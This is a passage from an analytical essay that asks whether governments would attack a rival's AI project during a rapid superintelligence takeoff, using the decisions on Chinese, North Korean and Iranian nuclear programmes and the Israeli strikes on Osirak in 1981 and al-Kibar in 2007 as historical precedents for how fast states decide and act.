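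The strategy calls mainly for the United States to make its own AI industry resilient enough that attacking it would achieve little, and to develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they evolve. Frelinger and Mueller stress that the aim is to avoid disaster during the race and leave later leaders as many options as possible, not to win the race or slow it.

MAIM is modeled on the Cold War, when peace rested on each side's ability to retaliate. Mazarr, who proposes a similar strategy called Resilient Equilibrium, argues that MAIM "inverts" this by relying on the constant threat of a first strike to keep the peace. Under Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Since neither would fully trust the promise, each would also watch the other closely and keep its own AI from falling far behind.

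A government that expects to be helpless after the last date on which a strike could work may attack on thin evidence before then. If it expects to survive a rival's lead, it can let the date pass and keep gathering evidence.

MAIM depends on data centres staying vulnerable, whereas the RAND analysts want them dispersed and protected. If a country began to protect its sites, its rival might be alarmed at losing its chance to strike, so the Rideout strategy could be most dangerous while it was half finished.

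It also requires defences against weapons that nobody has invented. If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, preparing to withstand it might be useless. Rendall and colleagues say that speculating about how it would do so may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

### China, North Korea and Iran: three strikes that governments put off

The United States had about three years to attack China's nuclear programme. Fuhrmann recounts in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* that by September 1961 officials were discussing how to anticipate a Chinese bomb, and that President Kennedy seriously considered force. The options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs to destroy key plants and using tactical nuclear weapons. In September 1964 President Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather let China test a bomb than attack it without provocation.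 China tested one the next month. American officials had recognised the danger and had the means to act, but they thought the military consequences would be too severe.

The United States came closer to attacking North Korea. When international inspectors found irregularities at its nuclear plants and asked for special inspections, North Korea announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. By June 1994 the Clinton administration was considering a strike on the reactor complex at Yongbyon and reinforcements for its troops in South Korea. William Perry, the defence secretary, later wrote that he and his colleagues "were prepared to risk a war to stop it". The administration did not go ahead with the strike because former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang that month and brought back an offer to freeze the programme. In October the two governments signed the Agreed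 Framework, under which North Korea would stay in the treaty and receive less dangerous reactors. The agreement did not last, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

Israel debated bombing Iran's nuclear sites from 2010 to 2012. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said in March 2012 that "none of us can afford to wait much longer", but by that January two successive heads of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had suggested that a nuclear-armed Iran would not threaten Israel's existence. Ehud Barak, then the defence minister, later explained why Israel had not attacked, in recordings that Israeli television broadcast in 2015. He said that the chief of staff would not confirm in 2010 that the armed forces were ready, that two senior ministers backed away from a strike in 2011, and that the timing clashed with a joint exercise with American forces in 2012.

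Lack of time did not stop any of these attacks. But they lapsed for different reasons, not all of which would apply to AI. The bargain with North Korea took about four months to negotiate after Carter's visit, and a government facing a short takeoff might not find a rival willing to freeze its work at once. Israel hesitated but attacked Iran 13 years later, in 2025. It was able to wait that long because Iran still had no bomb. A leader who postponed a strike during a takeoff might not get a second chance.

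### What predicted an attack

Three cases could be exceptions, so a longer list is useful. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) compiles every known instance between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state without nuclear weapons.

In the years that the dataset covers, Fuhrmann's survey describes attacks on three nuclear programmes: Germany's, at a plant in occupied Norway, Iraq's and Iran's. It describes six more that foreign governments seriously considered attacking but left alone: those of China, Israel, India, Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea. All six countries went on to build nuclear weapons. There were more attacks than programmes attacked, because some countries' sites were bombed repeatedly in wartime. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) analyses 16 attacks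 from 1942 to 2007. Only two of them, Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria, came in peacetime.

The list of abandoned strikes is less reliable than the list of attacks. Some abandoned strikes may still be secret, and "seriously considered" covers different degrees of commitment. India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, approved a raid on Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta and cancelled it at the last minute, whereas the Soviet Union went no further against South Africa than asking the United States for help.

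Fuhrmann and Kreps found that a state was more likely to attack, or to consider attacking, if it had previously been in a violent conflict with the target, if the target's government was highly autocratic, or if the two states' foreign policy interests diverged. In 2020, Fox and colleagues reran the original code on the original data and got the same result for earlier conflict, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the finding on new cases.

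A more recent case fits this view fairly well. In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) thought an attack on Iran was less likely than the news coverage implied, partly because neither Israel nor the United States had fought an open war with Iran. Israel attacked Iran in 2025, the year after the two countries began striking each other's territory directly.

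All three conditions would be present if the United States considered attacking a Chinese AI project. The two countries fought each other in Korea, China is autocratic, and their interests diverge widely. If China considered attacking an American project, its target would be a democracy, whereas every state attacked before it had the bomb was undemocratic.

One result from Fuhrmann and Kreps counts against the reluctance view. They found that the prospect of retaliation did not deter states, and that worries about international condemnation did not appear to influence them either. They concluded that governments would accept substantial costs if they felt threatened enough. Yet in his own survey, Fuhrmann attributes the American decisions not to strike China and North Korea to military costs. He attributes India's decision to back away from striking Kahuta to fear of condemnation, which he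 also considers part of the reason President Bush refused to bomb Syria's reactor in 2007. He acknowledges that many such factors were not statistically significant.

The two findings are easier to reconcile if fear of the consequences matters mainly at the last step. A government may start planning an attack despite the risk of retaliation, then decide not to order it because of that risk. An analysis that groups attacks with serious planning would largely miss this effect.

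More importantly, none of the targets in the dataset could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Fuhrmann's survey describes a few occasions when governments considered attacking countries that could. Some influential Americans called for strikes on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, and the Soviet Union thought about bombing China's nuclear facilities during their 1969 border crisis. Neither attack took place. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but this was during a war, and the missiles landed nowhere near the reactor. These few cases are a better guide than the larger dataset to whether the United States or China would strike the other, and they support the view that governments hold back.

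Leaders also tend to be most reluctant when an attack would do the most good. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the strikes that delayed a nuclear programme came well before any threat was imminent, when international law offers the least justification for them. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer writes in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011) that states have attacked enemies suspected of working towards a nuclear option, but left alone those on the verge of having a bomb. An early strike on an AI project would have to come while the project still looked like ordinary business.

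### Whether fear of permanent dominance would change the answer

Kennedy and Johnson could tolerate a Chinese bomb because the United States had far more nuclear weapons and would keep them. A rival's decisive strategic advantage would be harder to tolerate because it might be permanent. Leaders who believed a rival was close to gaining one might accept risks that their predecessors refused.

Rendall and colleagues also make this reply, though they give several reasons to doubt that states would fight over AI. They point to the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles that would not have given Moscow anything like permanent dominance. Patell and Guest agree that a government might risk nuclear war to save its country. Among views on how likely a preventive war is, they place Burdette and Demelash at the low end and Hendrycks and his co-authors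 at the high end.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, direct a similar argument at Americans who want to race to build superintelligence. People who favour a race usually assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states act rationally to survive. But a rational rival that also expected this advantage would have every reason to stop the United States, so people who favour a race cannot assume that the rival would do nothing.

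How far this reply goes depends on how sure leaders would be. Patell and Guest list three things that an adversary of the United States might doubt: that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would use the advantage to threaten other countries' survival. A simple calculation shows why these doubts matter. Suppose a leader regards subjugation and nuclear war as equally bad and is sure that a strike would work. Attacking then makes sense only if

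n < q,

where n is the chance that the strike leads to nuclear war and q is the chance that the rival will otherwise gain dominance and abuse it. If the leader gives each of the three propositions an even chance, allowing for the others, q is one in eight. The leader should then refuse any strike with more than a 12.5% chance of ending in nuclear war. If q rises to 90%, almost any risk becomes acceptable. A strike that might fail would have to be safer in both cases. Kennedy later put the odds of war during the missile crisis at between one in three and even, according to the presidential adviser Theodore Sorensen, so a risk of that size would be far too high for the doubtful leader and tolerable for the convinced one.

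Few leaders would make such a calculation, but the example shows how quickly their reluctance could fade once they were convinced. Clark concludes from the RAND report that teaching policymakers how powerful AI may become could itself make war more likely. Keeping them ignorant is also dangerous, because they would neglect the risk of losing control of AI and might first learn how powerful it may become during a crisis.

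Rendall and colleagues think leaders would be especially likely to risk war if a rival's AI were clearly undergoing an intelligence explosion. By then much of the takeoff might be over. A government that had been unwilling to strike, despite being able to for years, would want to act only when little time remained, and its success would depend on how fast it could move.

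## Osirak, 1981: the answer depends on where the count starts

Israel bombed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad two days after Prime Minister Menachem Begin gave the final order. Its air force had begun planning such a raid about three years earlier, and its diplomats had been trying to stop the reactor since before Iraq bought it. People can cite the case as evidence that governments are too slow for an AI takeoff or that they are fast enough, depending on whether they count the years of diplomacy and planning or only the last two days.

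### From the purchase to the raid

In late 1974 Iraq asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently. France refused, but offered a large research reactor that ran on uranium enriched to 93%, high enough for a bomb. The two governments signed a framework agreement in November 1975, according to *Operation Opera*, an account in Israel Defense by the former Israeli intelligence analyst Rafael Ofek.

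Israel knew about the deal before France and Iraq signed it. Its foreign minister, Yigal Allon, objected in Paris in April 1975. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford 2005) lists more than a dozen later approaches to France, Italy, West Germany and Iran. Israel also urged France to switch to a new fuel called Caramel, which was too weakly enriched for a bomb. France replied that Caramel was untested and that Iraq's contract specified the original fuel.

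In April 1979 saboteurs blew up the reactor's core in a French factory, days before its shipment to Iraq. Many people blamed the Mossad. Time's *Attack* put the resulting delay at two years, while Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Strike at Osirak* (2012) put it at six months. In June 1980 someone murdered the Egyptian head of Iraq's nuclear programme in a Paris hotel. The first enriched uranium reached Iraq that month.

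Meanwhile the air force was working on a plan. Ford traces it to 1977, when the defence minister, Ezer Weizman, asked for a practice attack at a range of more than 650 nautical miles. Air & Space Forces Magazine dates the first tentative planning for a strike on the reactor to 1978. Weizman later suspended the operation. He resigned in May 1980 after quarrelling with Begin, who took over the defence ministry and told the air force to resume preparations. In October 1980 the cabinet approved a strike in principle, by ten votes to six.

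Begin's government set five dates for the raid. It dropped the first, in November 1980, because most of the French technicians had fled the Iran–Iraq War and Israel assumed work on the reactor would stop indefinitely. Begin dropped a February date after his deputy, Yigael Yadin, repeated his objections, and a March date for reasons Time could not give. In May a committee of ministers let Begin choose the day. He chose 10 May according to Time, or 17 May according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but called the raid off again when opposition leader Shimon Peres asked him to.

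On 22 May an opposition politician, Moshe Shahal, learned of the plan from Weizman, who thought it "adventurist". At about the same time, Begin's office received two intelligence reports that Iraq might start the reactor as early as the first week of July. On 5 June Begin ordered the attack for 7 June. Eight F-16s took off that Sunday afternoon, reached the reactor an hour and 40 minutes later and destroyed it in 80 seconds.

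### One strike, six lengths

| Where the count starts | Date | Time until the raid |
|---|---|---|
| France and Iraq sign the framework agreement | November 1975 | About five years and seven months |
| The air force begins tentative planning | 1978 | About three years |
| Begin orders preparations to resume | After Weizman's resignation in May 1980 | About a year |
| The cabinet approves a strike in principle | October 1980 | Just over seven months |
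| Reports arrive of a start-up in early July | Around 22 May 1981 | About two weeks |
| Begin gives the final order | 5 June 1981 | Two days |

Israel had no warning delay, and its execution time was two days, so almost all of the five and a half years was decision time. Israel did not necessarily need that long to decide. The reactor was a building site for most of that period, which gave Israel time to try diplomacy and sabotage first.

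The October cabinet vote settled only that Israel would strike at some point, so the seven months between the vote and the raid may not be a fair measure of how fast a government can act, even though they start with a formal decision. The raid was first set for November, only weeks after the vote, so the government must have believed that its forces were nearly ready. Samuel Lewis, the American ambassador, suspected that they were ready even earlier. In a cable sent two days after the raid, *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility* (1981), he argued that Israel had planned an attack for the autumn of 1980 and shelved it when Iranian jets bombed the site on 30 September. The bombing did little damage but scared the technicians away for months.

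A government in Israel's position could therefore probably have struck within a few weeks of deciding to, if it already had trained pilots and suitable aircraft. Reaching that position took Israel about three years, but it wasn't hurrying the whole time. Weizman's suspension took up some of those years, and the first F-16s arrived only in July 1980. Even so, they came early by luck, because the United States had built them for Iran and offered them to Israel after the Shah fell.

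### What filled the seven months

The argument continued after the cabinet vote. Yadin and the interior and education ministers feared that a raid would damage relations with the United States. Yehoshua Saguy, the head of military intelligence, was among those who questioned whether Iraq could build a bomb at all, as Bennett Ramberg recounts in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy*. Begin had only a narrow majority in parliament, so he could not ignore his critics. Although Yadin had lost the October vote, he stopped the raid in February.

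Some of the delay came from hope that France would back down. At a meeting on 14 October Begin favoured an attack but wanted more talks with French and American diplomats first. Shortly afterwards, Israel's ambassador in Washington told him that Iraq now had 30 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. This changed his mind, and he called the emergency meeting at which he asked the cabinet to approve a strike. The talks continued anyway. Israel's foreign minister met the French president in November, and Peres met him in January.

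The American effort faded at the same time. Lewis had warned Washington in July 1980 that Israel might act within six months. On 17 December he assured Begin that the United States was pressing France and Italy, and he recommended that someone update Begin every two or three months, but nobody did. According to the Wilson Center's *A Lesson from the 1981 Raid on Osirak*, the incoming Reagan administration lost or dismissed Lewis's reports, and Begin probably took its silence for consent. When the new secretary of state, Alexander Haig, visited in April 1981, he could report only that the effort had failed.

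That left the French presidential election on 10 May. Peres expected his friend François Mitterrand to win and to make the reactor harmless. Peres sent Begin a letter that day, but the text published in *When Armageddon loomed*, by Begin's aide Yehuda Avner, mentions none of this. It asks Begin "to desist from this thing" and adds that the timing was especially bad. JTA's *Israel raid becomes tangled in election campaign politics* reported that, after the raid, Begin and Peres quarrelled in public over whether Peres had opposed the date or the attack itself. Mitterrand won, but then concluded he had to honour the contract. The postponement lasted three or four weeks.

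But fear of leaks was a reason to strike sooner. Every cancelled date left more people knowing about the plan, and by late May they included at least two opposition politicians and an embittered former minister. A single newspaper story could have put Iraq's air defences on alert, so Begin told as few people as possible. Most ministers learned that the raid was under way only when they reached his house at five o'clock, with the aircraft already well on their way to Iraq, according to a news agency report of the time that its author, Brooke Kroeger, republished in *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor June 7 1981*.

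Israel's own election, at the end of June, also made Begin hurry. He was behind in the polls and did not believe that Peres would attack the reactor. Ford considers domestic politics the main reason for the timing. Lewis thought that electoral considerations were "not totally absent", but also found Begin's claim of a narrow window credible. We cannot tell from the evidence which mattered more, because the election and the reactor's expected start-up fell within days of each other. A leader who expects to lose office may want to strike before leaving, and rivals and historians can easily mistake that personal deadline for the last date when a strike is practical.

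### How the start-up date set the deadline

In the autumn of 1980, Israeli military intelligence expected the reactor to start operating between July and November 1981. By June, Israel had narrowed this to early July or early September. If the earlier date was right, the raid came about three and a half weeks before the reactor was due to start. If the later one was right, Begin had almost three months, enough to wait for the election and to test Mitterrand's promise. He acted on the earlier date because Israel would have lost its chance to strike if he had waited and the reactor had started in July.

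The deadline had also moved over the years, partly because of Israel's sabotage in 1979. Without the sabotage, the reactor could have started in the summer of 1979, a year before Israel had any F-16s, if the longer estimate of the damage is right. If the shorter estimate is right, it could have started around January 1981, when the cabinet had approved a strike but Begin's ministers were still arguing about it. Ofek credits the sabotage with giving the aircraft time to arrive. In the inequality W + D + E < C, Israel lengthened C and did little to shorten D. The lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder are also supposed to lengthen C.

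The deadline may not have been firm. Richard Wilson, an American physicist who inspected the ruins in December 1982, disputed Israel's claim about fallout over Baghdad. If Wilson was right, Israel could have bombed the reactor after it started up and killed far fewer civilians than Begin feared. But Begin's government believed the deadline was real and planned around it.

Amos Yadlin, who flew one of the F-16s and later wrote *The Begin Doctrine* for INSS, an Israeli research institute, explains that such a deadline falls long before the reactor can contribute to a weapon. Israel therefore had to decide while the evidence that Iraq could build a bomb was still weak.

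### Whether the reactor could have produced a bomb

Israel was right that Saddam Hussein wanted nuclear weapons. In September 1975 he called the French deal "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon", and Iraqi records captured after 2003 show that he told aides between 1978 and 1981 that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel.

It is much less clear whether the reactor could have given him a bomb. Dan Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* collects estimates of how much plutonium it could have made in a year: about 8 kilograms according to Israel, 4 according to France, 2 according to Iraq and 1 according to the CIA. Even the most sophisticated bomb design needs about 5 kilograms. Iraq would have needed under eight months of operation to make that much by Israel's estimate, and five years by the CIA's. All these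 estimates assume that nobody noticed what Iraq was doing.

Reiter thinks somebody would have. French technicians were to work at the site permanently, and making one bomb's worth of plutonium would have meant moving highly radioactive rods, weighing up to 20 kilograms each, in and out of the reactor pool about 1,200 times. This work would also have used more fuel than ordinary research, and France controlled the supply. As a precaution, France allowed only one shipment of uranium into the reactor at a time, according to declassified documents described in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (2021).

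Defenders of the raid reply that Iraq could have shut the inspectors out. It did so for a few months after the Iranian attack in 1980, and that October the State Department asked Paris whether French officials still had access to the fuel. Reiter answers that some technicians kept their access, that inspectors later accounted for all the fuel, and that Iraq could not have run the reactor without foreign help. This is fairly convincing for the years when France stayed committed, but less so for the 1990s, because the agreement guaranteed French personnel a role at the reactor only until 1989.

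### Whether the raid helped or hurt

After the raid, Saddam Hussein released Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, Jafar Dhia Jafar, from detention and put him to work on a secret bomb. By Reiter's figures, the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. It switched from plutonium to enriched uranium, which Iraq could make in hidden plants without French supervision. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) goes further and concludes that the raid triggered a covert weapons programme that had not existed before. Drawing on interviews with Jafar and other scientists, she describes the earlier effort as directionless.

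The case for the raid is that Iraq still had no bomb when the Gulf War began in 1991. Jeremy Tamsett, whose argument Reiter describes and disputes, attributes this to the loss of the reactor, which forced Iraq onto a harder technical route. Braut-Hegghammer agrees that the new route was harder and slower, but finds that Iraq was on the threshold of a weapons capability a decade after the raid. Yadlin points out that the programme never recovered, and that the delay lasted far longer than anyone would have forecast on technical grounds.

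Yadlin is right about the length of the delay, but the raid did not cause most of it. Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, lost the war that followed, and had to let inspectors dismantle what the wartime bombing had missed. Jafar had estimated that the uranium plant would be ready by 1993 or 1994. The raid seems to have closed off a route to the bomb that would probably have failed and encouraged one that nearly succeeded. Even without the raid, Iraq might have turned to secret enrichment once inspectors had frustrated it at Osirak, though Reiter thinks it would have done so later.

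Begin's government made its mistakes despite having detailed intelligence. Israel had the reactor's engineering drawings and intercepted many of the project's calls and telegrams. Ofek recalls that when workers in Iraq lost a welding machine in 1980, analysts in Israel knew which room it was in. Such intelligence was very good for predicting when the reactor would be finished, but a poor guide to whether Iraq could use it to make bombs while French technicians were present. American assessments did not help much either. In December 1980 Lewis told Begin that American and Israeli experts differed only slightly on when Iraq could explode a nuclear device.

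Some of the facts that Begin relied on may have been wrong. The report of 30 kilograms of uranium led to the emergency cabinet meeting, but Reiter says France had shipped only about 12. The air force attacked on a Sunday because the government assumed that the foreign workers would have the day off. An Israeli intelligence officer had already worked out from the pattern of telephone calls that the site was quiet on Fridays and Saturdays but partly active on Sundays. He passed this on but never heard whether anyone used it. The raid killed a French technician, but Israel announced the next day that no foreign experts had been hurt. The UN Security Council circulated the announcement as *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981).

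A government rushing to judge a rival's AI project would face the same kinds of uncertainty, with less time to catch its errors. But at Osirak, having more time did not remove the errors. In May 1981 Peres told Begin that the reported deadlines were "not realistic" and that an attack meant to prevent a disaster could become a catalyst for one. Later research largely supports this warning. Begin had four weeks to consider it, and he was still complaining about Peres's "temerity" while the aircraft were in the air.

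## Syria's reactor, 2007: six months from discovery to strike

Israel discovered Syria's reactor at al-Kibar, in the desert beside the Euphrates, only when it was nearly finished, whereas it had known about Iraq's Osirak reactor before Iraq signed the contract for it. The Mossad showed Prime Minister Ehud Olmert proof of the Syrian reactor on 8 March 2007, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it on 6 September, 182 days later. Al-Kibar is therefore the clearest example of how long a government may take to act when a threat surprises it and little time remains to strike.

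### A warning delay of about six years

Syria probably began building the reactor in 2001, with North Korean help, according to *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria's Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor*, published in The National Interest, puts the start in 2002. By 2003, American analysts thought that meetings between North Korean nuclear specialists and senior Syrians probably concerned nuclear work. In 2005 they received signs of a joint project in the Deir ez-Zor region and found a large building there in satellite images, but they could not identify it. It had no power lines or visible cooling system, and Syria had added thin walls and a false roof to hide its resemblance to North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon.

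Israeli military intelligence noticed the building in the summer of 2006, according to Wertman's *When Israel Destroyed Syria's Nuclear Reactor* (2022). By 1 November it had concluded that the site was probably nuclear, and its director, Amos Yadlin, took the suspicion to Olmert. Meir Dagan, the head of the Mossad, dismissed it because he and his deputy thought Syria lacked the skill to build a reactor and could not have hidden one from Israel. Yadlin persisted, and in early March 2007 Olmert let the Mossad target the computer of Ibrahim Othman, the head of Syria's Atomic Energy Commission, who was attending a meeting in Vienna.

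The two agencies have quarrelled over the credit ever since. Tamir Pardo, a later head of the Mossad, called the episode "a resounding intelligence fiasco" and said that nobody would have known about the reactor without a few Mossad agents. Yadlin replied that military intelligence had found signs of it in 2006 (Al-Monitor, 2018). According to Ynetnews' *SAO*, a secret 2007 report by Israel's State Comptroller found "serious flaws" in the agencies' efforts to give warning, so Pardo seems to be right that there was a failure, whoever was to blame.

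When Israel obtained proof of the reactor, about nine-tenths of the time between the start of construction and the start-up date Israel expected had already passed. If the proof had come six months later, the reactor might already have been running.

The usual figure of six months also leaves out the time between suspicion and proof. Israel struck ten months after the assessment of 1 November 2006. For the first four of those months, ministers were not yet deliberating, and the intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether Syria was building a reactor, partly because one agency was confident that it would have noticed one.

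### From the photographs to the raid

*The Silent Strike* (Makovsky 2012) gives the fullest chronology, drawing on interviews with about two dozen Israeli and American officials. The table follows it except for the date of the August cabinet meeting, which comes from Wertman.

| Date in 2007 | Event | Days since 8 March |
|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Dagan shows Olmert the photographs | 0 |
| 18 April | Israel tells the US defence secretary, Robert Gates | 41 |
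| 17 June | President Bush and his advisers discuss the CIA's findings | 101 |
| 19 June | Olmert urges Bush in person to attack | 103 |
| 13 July | Bush declines | 127 |
| 1 August | Israel's security cabinet argues about when to strike | 146 |
| 5 September | The security cabinet votes to strike | 181 |
| 6 September | Israel destroys the reactor | 182 |

Some of the dates are uncertain. According to Wertman, Dagan reported to Olmert on 13 March, which would shorten the count to 177 days, and Olmert told Ynetnews that he received the information in mid-March (*Olmert*). Most accounts date Dagan's White House briefing to April, but Elliott Abrams, then a deputy national security adviser, who saw the evidence Dagan brought, remembers the visit as being in May (*Bombing the Syrian Reactor*, 2013).

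Othman's computer held about three dozen photographs taken inside the building, some showing North Korean workers. Olmert says he decided at once that Israel would destroy the reactor. He asked a small team under Yaakov Amidror, a former head of research in military intelligence, to check the material, and it agreed with the Mossad's assessment. From late March, the defence minister, the chief of staff and the heads of the three intelligence services, all of whom had signed secrecy agreements, met most Fridays. Planning for the attack began in the same weeks.

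Olmert wanted the United States to carry out the strike. He thought that Syria would be less likely to retaliate against the Americans, and that Iran would take the attack as a warning. Most of Israel's general staff thought Israel should act alone. The defence minister, Amir Peretz, told Gates about the reactor, and Dagan took the photographs to Washington.

Israel kept preparing while it waited for an answer. In early June the security cabinet, the committee of ministers that must approve military action, learned that Syria was digging channels to carry cooling water between the reactor and the Euphrates. The chief of staff, Gabi Ashkenazi, and the air force commander, Eliezer Shkedi, told the ministers their forces were ready to strike.

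Ehud Barak, a former prime minister and chief of staff, then replaced Peretz. He started on 18 June, according to *When Israel Struck Syria's Reactor* (Barak, 2022), and found that day that most of the officials he met with wanted to attack within a week or two. He rejected both of the plans they showed him. The first, a massive air attack that he called "Fat Shkedi" after the air force commander, would surely have destroyed the reactor, but it required fighting Syria's air force and air defences and might have started a war. The second, which officers had drawn up for a different mission, was much quieter but might have left the reactor standing.

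About a week later Shkedi proposed a smaller air raid. He said it could have been ready in a month but would take a little longer because he first had to finish the large plan. Yadlin suggested another quiet operation, which needed about two months. Barak ordered work on both and kept the large plan ready in case the secret got out.

After Bush declined, Olmert tried to persuade the cabinet to attack immediately. On 1 August a general began to read out the armed forces' recommendation that Israel strike as soon as possible. Barak ordered him to stop, saying that officers could not bring the cabinet a recommendation their minister had not seen. Olmert took the general's notes and read them out himself. Barak kept repeating that Israel must destroy the reactor, but he wanted to use all the remaining time to prepare. He feared another war like the one in Lebanon in 2006, when Israel had fought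 the armed group Hezbollah to a stalemate. In August an American ship delivered 35,000 tons of munitions and spare parts in case of war.

Olmert suspected that Barak had another motive for delay. An official inquiry into the Lebanon war was due to publish its final report around the end of the year, and Olmert thought Barak was waiting for the report to force Olmert from office so that he could lead the operation himself. Yadlin also believed that Barak had ulterior motives, but Shkedi found this hard to believe of a man with Barak's record. The rivals' own accounts are not enough to settle the question. The delay did achieve something, though, because the plan that Israel finally used did not exist when Barak took office.

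The cabinet voted on 5 September, with one abstention, and left the method and timing to Olmert, Barak and the foreign minister, Tzipi Livni. The three met as soon as the other ministers had gone and ordered the smaller air raid for that night. The bombs fell between 12.40 and 12.53 a.m., only hours after the order. According to Wertman, an American journalist had asked the Israeli embassy about a Syrian reactor the day before, and Ashkenazi told the cabinet that the strike could not wait. But Barak says he and Olmert had always meant to strike on the night of the vote, because such a decision would soon leak.

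### The same photographs, two standards of proof

Bush's instruction to his intelligence chiefs was "gotta be secret, and gotta be sure". Michael Hayden, the director of the CIA, said that consulting more experts made the agency more certain but put the secret at risk, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Red Teaming Nuclear Intelligence*. A CIA task force compared the Israeli photographs with American satellite images, matching windows, doors and ducts. Government imagery analysts and nuclear experts at the Department of Energy then checked the photographs. Finally, a "red team" assigned to find another explanation concluded that if the building was not a reactor, it was a fake reactor.

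By mid-June, two months after Israel had shared its discovery, Hayden could tell Bush with high confidence that the building was a reactor and that Syria and North Korea had cooperated on nuclear work for about a decade. He had medium confidence that North Korea had built the reactor, but only low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme.

Hayden later explained in *The intelligence system got it right on Syria* (Bangor Daily News, 2011) that he had told Bush the reactor was part of a weapons programme, because the CIA could think of no other use for it. The agency's "low confidence" referred to its lack of direct evidence for the rest of such a programme, such as a reprocessing plant, which extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel, or work on a warhead. Bush still treated the phrase as an obstacle. According to Ynetnews, he writes in his memoir that he told Olmert he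 could not justify attacking a sovereign country unless his intelligence agencies would "stand up and say it's a weapons program".

Olmert did not think Israel needed that finding. *Book excerpt*, from Katz's history of the raid, describes the two leaders arguing about it in the White House on 19 June. Olmert said that the missing weapons team might be hidden inside Syria's secretive military research centre. Even if it was not, he said, Syria would not need a missile, because it could drop a bomb from an aircraft, as the United States had done in Japan. He said Syrian aircraft could be over Israel within a minute of taking off.

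The two governments disagreed less about the facts than about which mistake would be worse. Israel worried more that holding back could let a hostile neighbour get the bomb, while Bush worried more about bombing a second Arab country over weapons that did not exist, four years after invading Iraq. He also expected to have to explain an attack in public, whereas Olmert planned never to admit to one.

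Accounts differ on how much the CIA's low confidence changed the American decision. Brookings' *Lessons of the Syrian Reactor* (2013) holds that intelligence agencies constrained Bush because they did not want their reports used to support another war. The journalist Bob Woodward went further, writing that CIA director Michael Hayden had deliberately framed his findings to discourage a strike, which Hayden denied. But Abrams, Cohen and Edelman, who all took part in the discussions, say in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* (2011) that Bush's advisers had few doubts about what the reactor was for and disagreed instead about how to respond.

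Their account fits what the main opponents of a strike said. Gates joked that every administration gets one preemptive war against a Muslim country and that this one had already had its war. Condoleezza Rice, the secretary of state, feared a wider war and had lost faith in Israel's armed forces after the war in Lebanon. She also wanted to protect talks with North Korea and a Middle East peace conference. Only Vice President Dick Cheney wanted American aircraft to bomb the reactor. A firmer finding from the CIA would have removed Bush's stated reason for refusing, but Gates and Rice would probably still have opposed a strike.

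The American standard was also strange for a decision with a deadline. Nuclear proliferation specialist Jeffrey Lewis asked in Arms Control Wonk's *Revisiting Bush's Decision on Al Kibar* (2011) why the failure to find a reprocessing plant had reassured anyone. Syria might have hidden it well, and the time to attack was before the reactor started. Abrams and his co-authors likewise warn that "foolproof evidence" usually arrives too late. A government that demanded proof of hostile purpose before striking an AI project could wait even longer, because there might be no separate weapons plant to find.

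International inspectors concluded in 2011 that the building was "very likely" a reactor, as WGBH's *Israel Acknowledges Having Bombed a Suspected Syrian Nuclear Reactor in 2007* (2018) notes. By 2012 nobody had found a reprocessing plant, but Syria had not allowed a search for one.

### What Bush told Olmert

On 13 July Bush telephoned Olmert with his answer, which was to expose the reactor and demand that Syria dismantle it under international supervision, backed by the threat of force. Olmert refused immediately because he thought Syria would drag out the talks until the reactor was running. Abrams had expected him to ask for a day to consult his advisers.

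The participants disagree about whether Bush approved of Israel acting alone. Bush writes in his memoir that Olmert did not ask for a green light and that he did not give one, and his officials told reporters the same in 2008. Gates, who had urged Bush to warn Israel off, wrote of Bush's "green light to Olmert" (quoted in Militarist Monitor's *Gates on the Israeli Tail's Attempt to Wag the Dog in 2007*). Abrams recalled in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Gates and Netanyahu* that Bush was "instantly and thereafter fine" with Olmert's decision. According to Doran's *Red Light, Green Light*, a review of Katz's book, Bush at first expected Israel to hold back, but said "We will not get in your way" once Olmert had made his position clear.

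These versions differ mostly over whether a promise not to interfere counts as permission. They agree that Bush did nothing to stop the attack and ordered his staff to keep it secret. American opposition therefore did not delay Israel after 13 July, though Israel had already waited 12 weeks for the American answer.

### When the fuel would go in

The deadline for a strike was the day Syria loaded the reactor with fuel and started it. Bombing it after that could have spread radioactive material into the Euphrates, which flows into Iraq, and Israel's atomic energy committee estimated that the contamination would endanger millions of people. As at Osirak, a bomb was much further off. Hayden said the reactor would have needed about a year of full operation to make enough plutonium for one or two weapons (Jeffrey Lewis, *Hayden Sticks to Al Kibar Size Estimate*).

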